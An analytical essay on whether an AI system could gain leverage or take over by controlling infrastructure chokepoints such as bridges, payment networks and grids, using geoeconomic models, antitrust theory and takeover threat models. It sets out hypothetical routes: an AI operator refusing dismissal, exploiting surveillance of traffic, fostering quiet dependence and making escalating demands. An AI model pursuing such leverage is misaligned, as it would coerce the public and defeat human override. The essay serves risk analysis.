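# Infrastructure chokepoints and the leverage they would give an AI system

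## What a chokepoint is and how an AI system could come to hold one

A chokepoint is a facility or input that many others need, that one holder controls almost entirely, and that nobody can replace quickly. Straits and canals are the old examples. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, a Wilson Center study, adds pipelines, power grids, chip factories, undersea cables, cloud platforms and the dollar payment system. Most research concerns how a government that controls a trade route or a payment network can extract concessions from other governments. People who study the risks of advanced AI ask whether an AI system that came to run such facilities could extract concessions from everyone who depends on them, which would give it power out of proportion to anything it owned.

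The word "chokepoint" is only useful if it is defined narrowly. Wood, for instance, excludes a general shortage of skilled workers, which can hold back a whole economy without giving anyone a single place to block it. Economists use a looser term, "bottleneck", for an input that rivals or customers must obtain from one supplier, but a bottleneck that customers could get around within a month is not a chokepoint.

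### A town with one bridge

Imagine an island town where food, wages and medicine all come across one lifting bridge from the mainland. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a paper on Hungary's battery industry, says that whoever controls a conduit like this has a chokepoint, but only when the same flow can't come through another.

Suppose trade is worth $100,000 a week to the town while the bridge is lowered. If the bridge were raised, a few rowing boats could sustain $30,000 of that trade. The $30,000 is the town's outside option, the best it can do if it refuses the bridge owner's demand and loses access. The town is therefore better off paying any amount below $70,000 a week than refusing. More generally, if V is what the target has while access continues, W is its outside option and d is what it would lose by complying, the target complies only if V − d ≥ W. The holder can therefore ask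 for at most V − W. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) bases its account of economic coercion on this inequality, which it calls the participation constraint.

Leverage is what a holder can make others concede, up to what they would lose if cut off. Clayton and colleagues describe power as the ability to get another party to do something it would otherwise not want to do, so the concession need not be money. The owner might ask for a seat on the council, or for the town to close its boatyard. Closing the boatyard would worsen the town's outside option and so raise what the owner could demand next time. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) makes the general point that outside options can be manipulated.

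Raising the bridge also costs the owner something, say $5,000 a week in lost tolls. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) defines economic power as the capacity to harm another more than oneself by withdrawing. It models a break in trade between every pair of eighty economies, holding prices fixed and letting each side find what substitutes it can in the short run. In the median pair, one country inflicted more than four times the loss it bore, measuring each loss against that country's own economic activity. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less. Only part of this carries over to an AI system, because its loss depends on what it is trying to achieve rather than on economic output. A system that ran on the grid it threatened to switch off could lose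 everything by carrying out the threat.

Replacement time is how long dependent parties need to bring a workable substitute into use. If the town can have a proper ferry running in ten weeks, refusal costs it $70,000 a week for ten weeks and little afterwards, so the owner can hope for about $700,000 in total, not a permanent weekly tribute. If the only substitute is a second bridge that takes three years to build, the owner can hope for far more. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) makes the lack of short-term substitutes one of three tests of a true chokepoint and compares medical masks with rare earths. In January 2020 the United States imported roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and shelves emptied when Beijing curbed exports. Within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mining project, by contrast, typically takes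 nine years to reach production.

Finally, the town council can send constables to the bridge house to lower the bridge. This is override, the power of a government or owner to take a facility back from whoever is running it. It hardly appears in the research on states because, as Clayton and colleagues note, there is little or no legal enforcement between countries. But a company, or an AI system running a company's equipment, operates inside some government's territory. So the theory of chokepoints comes mostly from cases that lacked one of the main limits on an AI system's leverage.

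### Why an outage is not yet leverage

If the lifting gear fails and the bridge sticks in the raised position, the town loses the same $70,000 a week, but nobody gains from it. Real disruptions of this kind are common. A blockage of the Suez Canal in March 2021 held up an estimated $9–10 billion of trade a day, and drought in 2023 and 2024 forced the Panama Canal to limit the number of ships it let through. Wood rightly cites both as evidence of how much depends on a few passages, but nobody could have ended the drought in return for a concession.

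In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, written in the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished taking something by brute force from coercing someone into handing it over. Harm coerces only if the victim can see it coming and can avoid it by giving way. The town must therefore believe the bridge owner's threat and be able to meet the demand, and the owner must be able to lower the bridge again afterwards. If the owner raises the bridge without making a demand, the council has nothing to agree to. Someone who threatens to destroy the bridge with dynamite loses that leverage once they do it.

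An actor can restore a service by ceasing to interfere with it. After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iran struck a small number of ships in the Strait of Hormuz with cheap drones and missiles. Fishman reports that tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing while operators of tankers carrying other Gulf states' oil balked, and that the jump in energy prices forced Washington to shift its war aims. Iran had this leverage without running the shipping lines because it could make the passage dangerous for some ships and safe for others.

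A coercer's promise to stop is often harder to believe than its threat. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, starts with the United States, whose threats are about as believable as threats get, yet an earlier review of fifteen prominent cases of American coercive diplomacy found no complete success. In the paper's survey experiment, Americans read about an invented dispute with China, in versions that varied China's power and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to give way when they believed both the threat and the assurance. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the assurance less so, a trade-off that *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls the assurance dilemma. A history of restraint made the assurance more believable.

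An AI system making its first demand would have no history of restraint to point to. The more control people thought it had over the bridge, the less reason they would have to expect only one demand. No one knows how well survey answers about a foreign state predict reactions to an AI system, but the reasoning does not depend on the coercer being a state.

Leverage can also exist without any outage. Schelling observed that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) treats this as a measurement problem, since the strongest threats are never carried out if the targets comply. If the bridge has stayed open for ten years, the owner might have no hold over the town, or the town might have been complying all along. Outage records measure dependence, so the size of V − W has to be estimated from other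 evidence.

Disruption may still benefit whoever causes it. Fishman separates measures that coerce a rival from measures that only weaken one, such as American controls on chip exports to China, which under two administrations aimed to contain Chinese technology rather than change Beijing's behaviour. A state that wants to weaken a rival should cut it off immediately, but coercion works better if the state lets the rival's dependence grow and holds back the threat. By that reasoning, an AI system seeking leverage would run the bridge extremely well for a long time, as would an AI system that was not seeking leverage.

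### Owner, operator, intruder

An AI system could come to hold the bridge by owning it through a company, by operating it for somebody else, or by gaining access to its controls without permission. These routes differ mainly in how easily someone can override the holder.

Ownership would have to run through a company with human directors or shareholders somewhere in its structure, since whether an AI system can legally own anything is a separate question. The advantage of ownership is that courts and police defend the owner's possession, and the owner may openly refuse service within limits. But ownership is also conspicuous, so regulators know whom to order to restore service.

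Under delegation, the town still owns the bridge but lets an AI system decide when to lift it, because the system costs less than the old bridge-keeper. This gives the system operational control, which is the practical ability to run, degrade or stop a facility, whoever owns it. The town has the formal right to dismiss the system at any time, but in practice it can do so only if someone still knows how to operate the bridge by hand.

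An AI system can also have some parts of operational control without others. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) distinguishes a "chokepoint effect", the ability to cut others off from a network, from a "panopticon effect", the ability to watch what passes through it. It found that in internet communications, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information but lacked domestic institutions that would let it demand that other states be excluded. An AI system that keeps the bridge's traffic log can likewise see who crosses but may have no way to stop anyone.

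An intruder needs neither money nor anyone's trust, but it holds its position only until the rightful operator shuts it out, and making a demand reveals the intrusion. Its promises also have little credibility, because it may soon lose control of the infrastructure. Unauthorised access is therefore much better suited to disruption than to bargaining.

One route can turn into another. An operator that refuses dismissal legally becomes an intruder but keeps the same control over the machinery.

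### Whose ends

People could use AI to take control of a chokepoint for themselves. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe an actor that controls indispensable AI infrastructure, such as computing power or the models on which governments and industries rely, and uses it to dictate terms. Their concern is that a few people or organisations could gain power over the rest. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes AI takeover, in which AI systems themselves seize power, from this case and from a slower process in which AI spreads until the world becomes too complex for people to steer.

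The subject here is an AI system acting for its own ends. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts a system as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. The same test works for control of the bridge. It excludes a controller that raises the bridge because of a software fault or because its owner said to. It will sometimes be hard to tell from outside whether a system is acting for itself, since the people who own an AI-run company may believe that they are the ones using the AI. Evidence about what bridge owners can extract applies whether the system acts for itself or for its owners, but evidence about what bridge owners want does not apply to both.

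### Three views, and where they part

Some argue that an AI system could gain broad leverage by controlling only a few chokepoints. They build on Farrell and Newman's finding that global networks route money and information through a few hubs that users can hardly avoid. If an AI system controlled the right hub, they argue, it could pressure everyone who depends on that hub while owning little else.

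Sceptics think the owners of bottlenecks have less power than they seem to, because customers find substitutes, governments step in, and an owner that cuts everyone off loses its own income. Clayton and colleagues, who themselves theorise about chokepoint power, write that most threats are not powerful and most industries are not strategic.

On the remaining view, an AI system gains control of chokepoints without anyone seizing them. According to *Takeover Not Required* (2025), people will willingly hand over critical systems and, by default, will miss any brief chance to take them back. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that presents its authors' own views, not the institute's.

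A person can hold both the second and third views, doubting that bridge owners get rich by threats while expecting the town to give the bridge away. The views still differ on four questions.

Clayton and colleagues argue in their 2026 essay that a target must accept whatever terms it can get when someone else controls 95 percent of an input, but that at 85 percent it has enough of an alternative for the leverage to fall away rapidly. The bridge example makes this plausible. If a footbridge could carry a tenth of the usual traffic, people would use it for medicine and flour first, so it would remove much more than a tenth of the harm. If Clayton and colleagues are right, an AI system that controls most of a network might have little more leverage than one that controls half of it.

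It is unclear whether a small stake in a chokepoint gives its holder enough control to decide how it is used. Someone with five percent of the bridge company's shares has five percent of the votes, which may never determine when the bridge is raised. This matters because much of the chokepoint argument's appeal lies in the idea that small holdings can give large power. The doubt doesn't affect those who expect people to delegate the operation of chokepoints to AI systems, since an operator may own no shares.

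*How long does leverage last?* *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that concentrated control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology is a durable form of power that tends to entrench itself. Clayton and colleagues expect targets to adapt both before and after a threat, and Fishman describes them as adapting from the day a restriction takes effect. In the case of the bridge, people would start using the ferry the first time the bridge was raised. But even ten weeks of leverage might be enough for an AI system if the town's first concession was irreversible.

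*Would an AI system want a chokepoint?* Bales distinguishes power over others, which the bridge owner has, from power to do things, which a boatbuilder can gain without taking any from the neighbours. Instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means such as resources and power serve a wide range of final goals, is about power to do things. Bales sees two reasons why it might lead an AI system to want power over people as well: to direct their labour, and to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Both reasons apply only to systems of intermediate ability, because a weak system could not get such power and a vastly stronger one would gain little from human work and have little to fear from human resistance. A system of intermediate ability might do better through trade than force, since people would retaliate against force, perhaps with other AI systems on their side. Leverage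 over a bridge falls somewhere between trade and force. Bales allows that an AI system might use economic leverage to gain power over people without force, but adds that this makes the case for human disempowerment more complex, because someone has to show why, and in what ways, such dealings would disempower anyone.

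## The case that control of a few chokepoints would be enough

People who think an AI system would need to control only a few chokepoints, and could leave farms, factories and armies to humans, cite history, political scientists' work on networks, and an economic model that estimates what a given share of supply is worth. The historical examples are the most vivid evidence but also the weakest.

### Forts on the sea lanes

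Small forces have taken control of much larger societies, as the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). The essay responds to the assumption that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over the world. Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires on land, but Afonso de Albuquerque's campaigns in the Indian Ocean are more relevant to chokepoints, because Portugal targeted ports and straits and left most of the land alone.

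According to Macmillan's textbook extract *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, European economies lagged behind Asia's at the time, but Portuguese ships could outgun and outmanoeuvre the navies they met. Portugal soon had fortified bases at Mombasa, Hormuz, Goa and Malacca. Netchev's *Map of the Portuguese Commercial Empire, c. 1580* lists control of maritime chokepoints among the aims of the expansion. The Portuguese used their bases to make Asian merchants buy passes and to seize ships that sailed without one. Much like the bridge owner, a small kingdom was collecting money from trade in goods it neither owned nor carried.

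The analogy has two weak points. As the Macmillan extract notes, Portugal took most of these bases by force from small and weak states. It got Macao, on the coast of a strong state, by bribing and negotiating with Chinese officials. Today's payment systems and power grids are mostly in strong states. Portugal also had better guns before it had the forts, and used them to win the forts. The case therefore shows that superior force can capture chokepoints, but not that chokepoints can replace force, which is what an AI system without an army would need.

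Portugal also never closed the last open route, through the Red Sea, so merchants still had an alternative to the routes it controlled. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and by the middle of the century large amounts of pepper were again reaching the Mediterranean through the Red Sea.

The Portuguese crown also had less control over all this than one might infer from the map. Polónia (2015), in *Portuguese Seafarers*, describes a crown that had neither the money nor the administration to run such an enterprise, which depended on private individuals, including Asians and Africans, who cooperated voluntarily or under coercion. An AI system that couldn't act physically could also recruit helpers, but they would have their own interests and could change sides.

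Finally, Kokotajlo picked three successes, and nobody has counted the small expeditions that tried something similar and died of fever or were defeated. Kokotajlo acknowledges not being a historian and says that the cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo reports having read more history and holding the same overall opinion.

The Suez crisis of 1956 is a better precedent, because the United States got its way without using military force. Britain had sent troops to the canal while speculators were attacking the pound. The United States threatened to withhold its support for Britain's currency reserves, and the British government pulled its troops out. Clayton and colleagues use the episode as an example of a financial threat. It shows that someone who controls one vital source of financial support can make a major military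 power reverse a military decision. But that support mattered so much because a currency crisis had already begun, and the United States was the strongest state in the world.

### Why networks grow hubs

The way networks grow explains why such lifelines exist. A network is a set of points with links between them, such as banks and their dealings with one another. Farrell and Newman draw on research showing that links in large networks tend to concentrate on a few points. Newcomers are slightly more likely to connect to a point that already has many connections. Many services become more valuable as more people use them. The best-connected members also learn the most, so others want to connect to them. Each effect reinforces itself, so a network that began without a centre can end up with a few hubs that almost everyone depends on.

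SWIFT is the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Banks in Europe and America built it in the 1970s because they worried about depending on a messaging system that a rival bank in New York was developing. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it, and a bank could not have done without it unless it persuaded most of the others to leave too.

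Governments then found two uses for it. The first was the panopticon effect. An international anti-money-laundering body asked SWIFT for its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT found hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The Treasury secretly used the data for years to trace terrorist financing.

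Iran faced the chokepoint effect in 2012. The US Senate's banking committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT itself, and the European Union then banned financial messaging services for listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected those banks, including Iran's central bank. In the nuclear negotiations that followed, Iran's foreign minister made lifting the ban a top priority, and it became a key part of the eventual deal.

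Washington got a great deal from a cooperative it did not own, which is why this story appeals to people who fear AI control of chokepoints. But SWIFT itself ran the hub throughout this period and gained no leverage from it. It tried to stay out of politics, then did what the governments with legal power over it told it to do. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this, since it says a state can use a hub only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and the domestic institutions to give it orders. An AI system that took over running SWIFT would be in the cooperative's position, and governments would send the subpoenas to its owners.

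*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as "an actor" using its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, and an actor need not be a state. SWIFT obeyed because the banks that govern it want to stay within the law. An AI system with other aims might not obey, but its leverage would then depend on how long it could hold the controls against the authorities, which a central position in a network does not determine.

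The panopticon effect carries over to AI more easily than the chokepoint effect, because to cut somebody off an AI operator has to defy or persuade its owners, whereas it can watch just by doing its job. What it learns could also give it considerable leverage in a later negotiation. If the bridge-keeper can read every cargo list, it knows which households have a month of flour and which would go hungry within days, so it knows how much each would concede.

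Farrell and Newman don't claim that every market has a single point of control. Oil, for example, has too many buyers and sellers to have one. So the argument must next distinguish chokepoints from facilities that are merely large.

### Fishman's tests

Fishman offers three tests for a chokepoint. A single country or a coalition of close allies must have a near monopoly, buyers must have no short-term substitute, and the holder must be able to hurt its target badly while suffering little itself.

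The threshold for a near monopoly is high. The dollar is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign-exchange trades, and the American company Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it buys only about 13 percent of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market completely could still sell to nearly nine-tenths of the world. President Trump expected that being the largest importer would let the United States use tariffs to make other countries do what he wanted. In 2025 American tariffs sharply reduced Brazil's and China's sales to the United States, but both countries set annual records for total exports.

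Rare earths meet the requirement that a chokepoint have no ready substitute, but medical masks do not. Fishman adds that for services, the number of users matters as much as the cost of building an alternative. Anyone can write the software for a payment network, but the network is of little use until other people join.

Canada shows why the third test is needed. Washington's leverage looks strong on the first two tests, because Canada sends more than three-quarters of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect its pipelines. But American refineries and power grids rely on Canadian supplies, and one economist estimated that a 25 percent tariff on Canada would cost American households about $700 each. Washington exempted most Canadian goods, and by December 2025 the average tariff Canada actually faced was 3.1 percent, the lowest among America's main trading partners.

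A company would fail this third test because it needs the bridge's tolls, but an AI system that didn't need them might pass, provided it also didn't depend on what crosses the bridge.

Fishman also suggests that if American companies keep their lead, businesses around the world could come to depend on their AI models, which would give Washington another chokepoint. This possibility would suit the argument even better, because the AI system would itself be the chokepoint. If it did everyone's accounts, scheduling and programming, it could withhold that work without taking over a bridge, a bank or a grid. Fishman's tests would still apply, though, and the system would fail the first two if its customers could quickly switch to a competitor's model.

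### What a share of supply is worth

Fishman's tests give a yes or a no. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the first two into a quantity. They start from the same gap as the bridge example, between what a target has with access, V, and what it has without, W. Here V and W are the profits of a country's producers, and the holder's power over that country is

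$$\text{Power} = \log V - \log W$$

The logarithm makes the gap proportional, so rich and poor targets can be compared. A value of 0.1 means losing access would cost the country's producers a little under 10 percent of their profits. As with the bridge, the holder can demand no more than that loss.

If producers combine their inputs in a standard way, economists can estimate this gap from what the producers buy and how easily they could buy something else. The simplified version of the formula is

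$$\text{Power} = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\sum_{G}\Omega_{G}\,\frac{1}{1-\varsigma_{G}}\,\log\left(1-\Omega_{GR}+\Omega_{GR}\,(1-\omega_{G})^{\frac{\varsigma_{G}-1}{\sigma_{G}-1}}\right)$$

- $G$ is a sector. The paper uses two, finance and everything else, and adds up the results.
- $\Omega_{G}$ is the share of the country's spending on inputs that goes to that sector.
- $\Omega_{GR}$ is the part of the sector's spending that goes to foreign suppliers.
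- $\omega_{G}$ is the part of that foreign supply which the holder controls and could cut off.
- $\sigma_{G}$ measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. A high value means that it is easy.
- $\varsigma_{G}$ measures how easily they can replace foreign supply with supply from home.
- $\beta$ measures how much output grows when inputs grow. At 0.8, a producer that doubles all its inputs gets about 74 percent more output. The closer $\beta$ is to one, the thinner the profits, and the more of them a rise in costs will wipe out.

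A hypothetical country spends 5 percent of its input budget on finance and buys half of that abroad. These two shares are illustrative, but the other values are the paper's own for finance. $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 1.78. $\varsigma$ is half of $\sigma$, 0.89, because home suppliers tend to replace foreign ones less well than foreign suppliers replace each other.

Suppose the holder controls 95 percent of the foreign supply and withdraws it. The few remaining foreign suppliers are such a poor replacement that the same foreign services would in effect cost about 47 times as much. The country can also use its own banks, so the cost of finance as a whole rises only about eightfold. Finance is a small part of the budget, so the total cost of inputs rises by only 11 percent. But profits are thin, and that increase removes about 35 percent of them. The formula gives a power of 0.42.

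The same steps for smaller shares give:

| Share of foreign supply controlled | Effective price of foreign supply | Rise in total input costs | Power | Loss of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 times | 11% | 0.42 | 35% |
| 85% | 11 times | 7% | 0.26 | 23% |
| 75% | 6 times | 5% | 0.19 | 17% |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 2% | 0.09 | 9% |

Going from 85 to 95 percent control of the supply adds as much power as the first 70 points did. Going from 95 to 99 percent would add another 0.26, as much as the first 85 points. Most of the leverage comes at the highest shares because the harm to the target depends on how little supply is left, which is a twentieth at 95 percent control and a hundredth at 99 percent.

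Still, a holder's power falls less sharply as its share shrinks than Clayton and colleagues suggest when they contrast 95 percent with 85. With their values for finance, a holder at 85 percent keeps about three-fifths of the power it had at 95, and a holder at 75 percent has twice the power of one at 50. An AI system that controlled most of a network would therefore have noticeably more power than one that controlled half, but much less than one that controlled nearly all of it.

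How easily buyers can switch matters as much as the share. For goods and other services, the paper sets $\sigma$ at 6 and $\varsigma$ at 3. With those values, 95 percent control in the same example gives a power of 0.04, a tenth of the figure for finance. Even complete control would give no more than 0.07, because home producers could take over. In finance, the loss grows without limit as the holder approaches complete control. The ease of switching also explains how Nvidia can pass Fishman's test with a share of just over 85 percent, the level at which Clayton and colleagues expect targets to have real alternatives. That share may be enough if the remaining chips are poor substitutes.

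These switching values are hard to measure, according to the paper. The 1.78 for finance is a weighted average of two estimates from one earlier study, 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. If the true value were 3, and $\varsigma$ were again half of that, 95 percent control would yield 0.12 instead of 0.42, less than a third as much, though the curve would keep its shape.

The best support for the view that a few chokepoints are enough comes from comparing sectors. Suppose the holder supplies 90 percent of a country's foreign finance and half of its foreign goods. In a slightly simpler version of the formula, with $\varsigma$ set to one, a dollar the country spends on the holder's finance gives the holder about 32 times as much power as a dollar spent on the holder's goods. The holder could give up much of its ordinary business and lose little leverage, as long as it kept the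 finance.

Trade data from 2019 fit this picture. Nearly all of China's estimated power comes from manufacturing. Finance is a small part of most countries' spending, yet it is an important source of American power. It becomes more important when America's allies are included, because together they often control more than 80 or 90 percent of the foreign financial services that a country uses, which is close to complete control. An AI system might have a similar coalition if several competing companies ran copies of it. No single company would have a near monopoly, but the copies could have one if they acted together.

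Russia is the closest thing to a test of the curve. After annexing Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, and the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Clayton and colleagues attribute this partly to those preparations, which would fit a curve where a small alternative removes a lot of leverage. But China and India also continued to buy Russian oil, which kept money coming in, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

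### Several inputs at once

A holder can also threaten to withdraw supplies from several sectors at once. In the simplified formula, the sectors' contributions to power add up. If the country in the example depended in the same way on a second sector of the same size, and the holder controlled 95 percent of its foreign supply, power would double to 0.85 and the threatened loss would rise to 57 percent of profits. Controlling half the foreign supply in five such sectors gives power of 0.46, slightly more than near-complete control of one. But those five sectors make up a quarter of the country's spending on inputs, so the power comes from the size of the holdings, and the example hardly shows that a few chokepoints would be enough.

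Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, give a further reason why combined threats work. In their model, suppliers deliver before buyers pay, and no court can enforce payment. A supplier's only recourse against a buyer who doesn't pay is to stop delivering. Suppose someone coordinates all the suppliers, so that a buyer who cheats one loses them all. The buyer then has much more to lose by cheating, so suppliers can safely deliver larger orders on trust, which benefits the buyer. The coordinator can demand some of that gain in return. Their example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which bundles loans with trade. Because a borrower that defaults also risks losing the trade, it can borrow more than it otherwise could, and China can ask for political concessions in return.

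This result is uncomfortable because the target joins willingly and may be better off for it. An AI system that handled payments, freight and insurance for the same customers could offer this service. It would know who had failed to pay whom, and could refuse to provide any of the three to customers who hadn't paid. Businesses might well welcome the fall in fraud. But the system could by then threaten every one of them with the loss of all three, and could use that threat for other purposes.

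The holder of a chokepoint can also affect people it has no direct control over. When the United States pressed European governments and firms to stop using telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, it made the equipment less attractive elsewhere too, because such technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Similarly, a holder that persuaded a few large banks not to join a new payment network might cause the network to fail for everyone.

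*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* models how this can increase the holder's power. The holder first demands that other countries use its payment service more and their own less. Their own services then get worse because fewer people use them, and W falls. But the countries in the model anticipate this. In the simplest version, they all cut themselves off from the holder completely, even though all of them would be better off without coercion and the need to defend against it. A holder that credibly limits its demands does better, because countries keep using its service.

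Countries can only defend themselves in this way if they know there is a holder to defend against. Few people would build a second payment system to guard against the software that runs the first one. Dependence on an AI system that nobody suspected could therefore grow without provoking the usual response, which may be the strongest point for this view. But a spare system works against any holder, whichever one its owners built it to guard against. Fishman reports that European governments are paying for cloud services outside American reach because they fear Washington, and those services might also be outside the reach of an AI system that ran the American ones.

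### Where the model stops

Clayton and colleagues built their model for states, so it leaves out override, in which a government takes the facility back. For an AI system inside a country, W has to include what the target would have after an override. If the government could retake the facility in an afternoon, W would be nearly as large as V, whatever share of supply the system controlled.

The formula also leaves out Fishman's third test. It measures how much the target would lose but not how much the holder would lose by carrying out the threat, so a country that would ruin itself scores as highly as one that would barely be harmed. It also ignores any chokepoints the target holds. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a later Foreign Affairs cover story, Farrell and Newman describe the United States discovering that other powers can now use chokepoints against it, as it has long done to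 them. An AI system needs chips, electricity and data centres, and the suppliers of all of these could threaten it in return.

Clayton and colleagues assume that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases among the remaining suppliers, so their formula leaves out the very short run, when existing arrangements are hard to change. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American components. Within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped, and by Fishman's account it survived only because Xi Jinping asked Trump for a reprieve. The formula would have badly understated that threat. It would understate a threat to stop all card payments for three days even more, and an AI system that expected to lose control of a facility soon would be more likely to threaten something like that than a long embargo. But the formula could overstate the threat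 of an embargo lasting years, because it doesn't account for the new suppliers that people would build in that time.

The formula also describes one small country being cut off while prices in the rest of the world stay the same. If whoever held the facility cut everyone off at once, all the users would turn to the same few alternatives, and the prices of those would soar. The losses would be larger than the formula suggests, but more people would also have a reason to take the facility back.

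The size of the threatened loss also limits what a holder could demand. The 35 percent in the example is a share of profits, and under one simple assumption in the paper profits are a fifth of national income, so the loss is about 7 percent of income. A government might change a law, drop an investigation or sign a contract to avoid a recession that severe, but it would not hand over the country. Anyone who thinks a few chokepoints would be enough for an AI system to take control has to argue either that a sudden shock would be far worse than this, or that the system could take control through a series of smaller demands, each of which left people less able to refuse the next.

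## The case that bottleneck owners have less power than they seem to

A company that controls a bottleneck, something its competitors need, might deny or degrade their access to it in order to restrict competition in another market. Economists call this foreclosure. American antitrust officials worried about it a great deal until the 1970s, when a group of economists and lawyers known as the Chicago School argued that the owner of a bottleneck usually gains nothing from foreclosure. If they are right, a bottleneck is worth only what its owner can charge for access.

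### One profit, collected once

Suppose 100 shops would each pay up to $10 a month to take card payments. Several payment firms compete to serve them, and serving a shop costs a firm $2 a month. All these firms need access to one network, whose owner bears no extra cost for serving them. Competition leaves the payment firms no profit, so a shop pays the network's fee plus $2. The owner can therefore set the fee at $8 a shop and earn $800 a month.

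Now suppose the owner drives out the payment firms and serves the shops itself. It still can't charge more than $10, because the service is worth only that much to a shop, and it now pays the $2 cost itself. It earns $800, as before. Hart and Tirole (1990), in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure*, quote the legal scholars Posner and Easterbrook as saying that "there is only one monopoly profit to be made in a chain of production."

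Excluding a rival can even lose the owner money. If a payment firm finds a way to serve shops for $1, the owner can raise its fee to $9 and earn $900. If the owner shuts that firm out to protect its own payment business, whose costs are still $2, it goes back to earning $800.

*Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* (Farrell and Weiser, 2003) makes the same point with a games console. (This Farrell is an economist, not Newman's co-author.) Players would pay $100 for the console if many studios competed to make games for it, but only $70 if its maker monopolised the games. If the monopoly earned the maker $20 a player, it would still lose $30 a player on the console, so it does better by supporting competing studios.

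The owner still collects the whole $800 that the shops would pay for access, but it can't collect it twice. The same should hold for concessions other than money, although the Chicago School was not writing about those. A shop paying a fee of $8 loses nothing if the owner cuts it off, so an owner that also wanted the shops' sales records, which each shop would give up only for $3 a month, would have to lower its fee to $5. In the bridge example, V − W limits the total value of what the owner can demand, and tolls count toward that limit. An AI system that ran the network for free would therefore have more remaining leverage over the shops than a monopolist charging $8.

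*Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration* (Riordan, 2005) sets out several assumptions that the argument rests on. The argument assumes that the owner wants profit and that nobody can easily enter its market. It also assumes that customers use a fixed amount of the owner's input for each unit they sell, so they can't economise when the price goes up. Finally, it assumes that the owner can make customers a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is least plausible when it has only a few large customers.

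Economists studied American rail routes where one railway controlled the whole line but others competed with it on part of the way. Shippers using the whole route did significantly better where there was more of this partial competition. Under the single-profit argument, it should have made no difference to them, because the railway that controlled the rest of the route could raise its price there. Riordan suggests that regulators may have held down that price, or that the connecting railways had some bargaining power of their own.

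The finding counts against the argument as the Chicago School stated it, but it hardly makes bottleneck owners look stronger, since they failed to collect even the one profit the theory allowed them. That failure does give them a motive to exclude rivals, because an owner that can't collect the profit through its access fee may seek it in the adjacent market.

### The temptation to oversell

Hart and Tirole found a reason an owner might fail to collect its profit even without a regulator or a tough customer. Suppose the owner of the town's bridge sells crossings to two hauliers, who bring in flour. Each load sells for $12 minus 10 cents for every load that crosses that week. Suppose also that nobody has any other costs.

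1. The owner would do best if 60 loads crossed. They would sell for $6 each and bring in $360, more than any other number of loads.
2. It therefore offers each haulier 30 crossings for $180, which is what 30 loads will fetch.
3. Once the first haulier has agreed, the owner can do better by privately offering the second 45 crossings. With 75 loads arriving, the price falls to $4.50, and the second haulier's flour fetches $202.50. The owner can charge up to that amount, $22.50 more than before.
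4. The first haulier has paid $180 for the right to bring in flour that now sells for $135.
5. Any haulier who can foresee this will refuse to pay $180 in the first place.

The owner stops being tempted only when each haulier has 40 crossings. Then 80 loads arrive, the price is $4, and the owner earns $320. The owner has a monopoly on the bridge but can't earn the monopoly profit, because nobody believes its promise to restrict traffic.

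The problem gets worse with more customers. In this example, an owner that sells to $n$ hauliers keeps the following share of the $360:

$$\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}$$

The owner earns 89 percent of the monopoly profit with two hauliers, 56 percent with five, 33 percent with ten and 4 percent with a hundred. Rey and Tirole (2006), in *A Primer on Foreclosure*, show that the profit also falls towards zero under more general assumptions about demand. They compare the owner to a patent holder who keeps selling licences. Each new licence makes the earlier ones worth less, so the first buyers won't pay much.

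The owner can solve this problem by buying one of the hauliers. Any load it lets the other haulier carry then lowers the price of its own flour, so it sells the other haulier nothing and earns the full $360. A contract to deal with only one haulier can have the same effect, but Hart and Tirole say it might fail because the haulier may not be able to check who else is crossing and because courts have been hostile to such contracts.

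A rule against discrimination, though meant to protect the hauliers, can also restore the owner's monopoly. Rey and Tirole point out that an owner who has to offer everybody the same terms can't make the secret deal that everyone fears.

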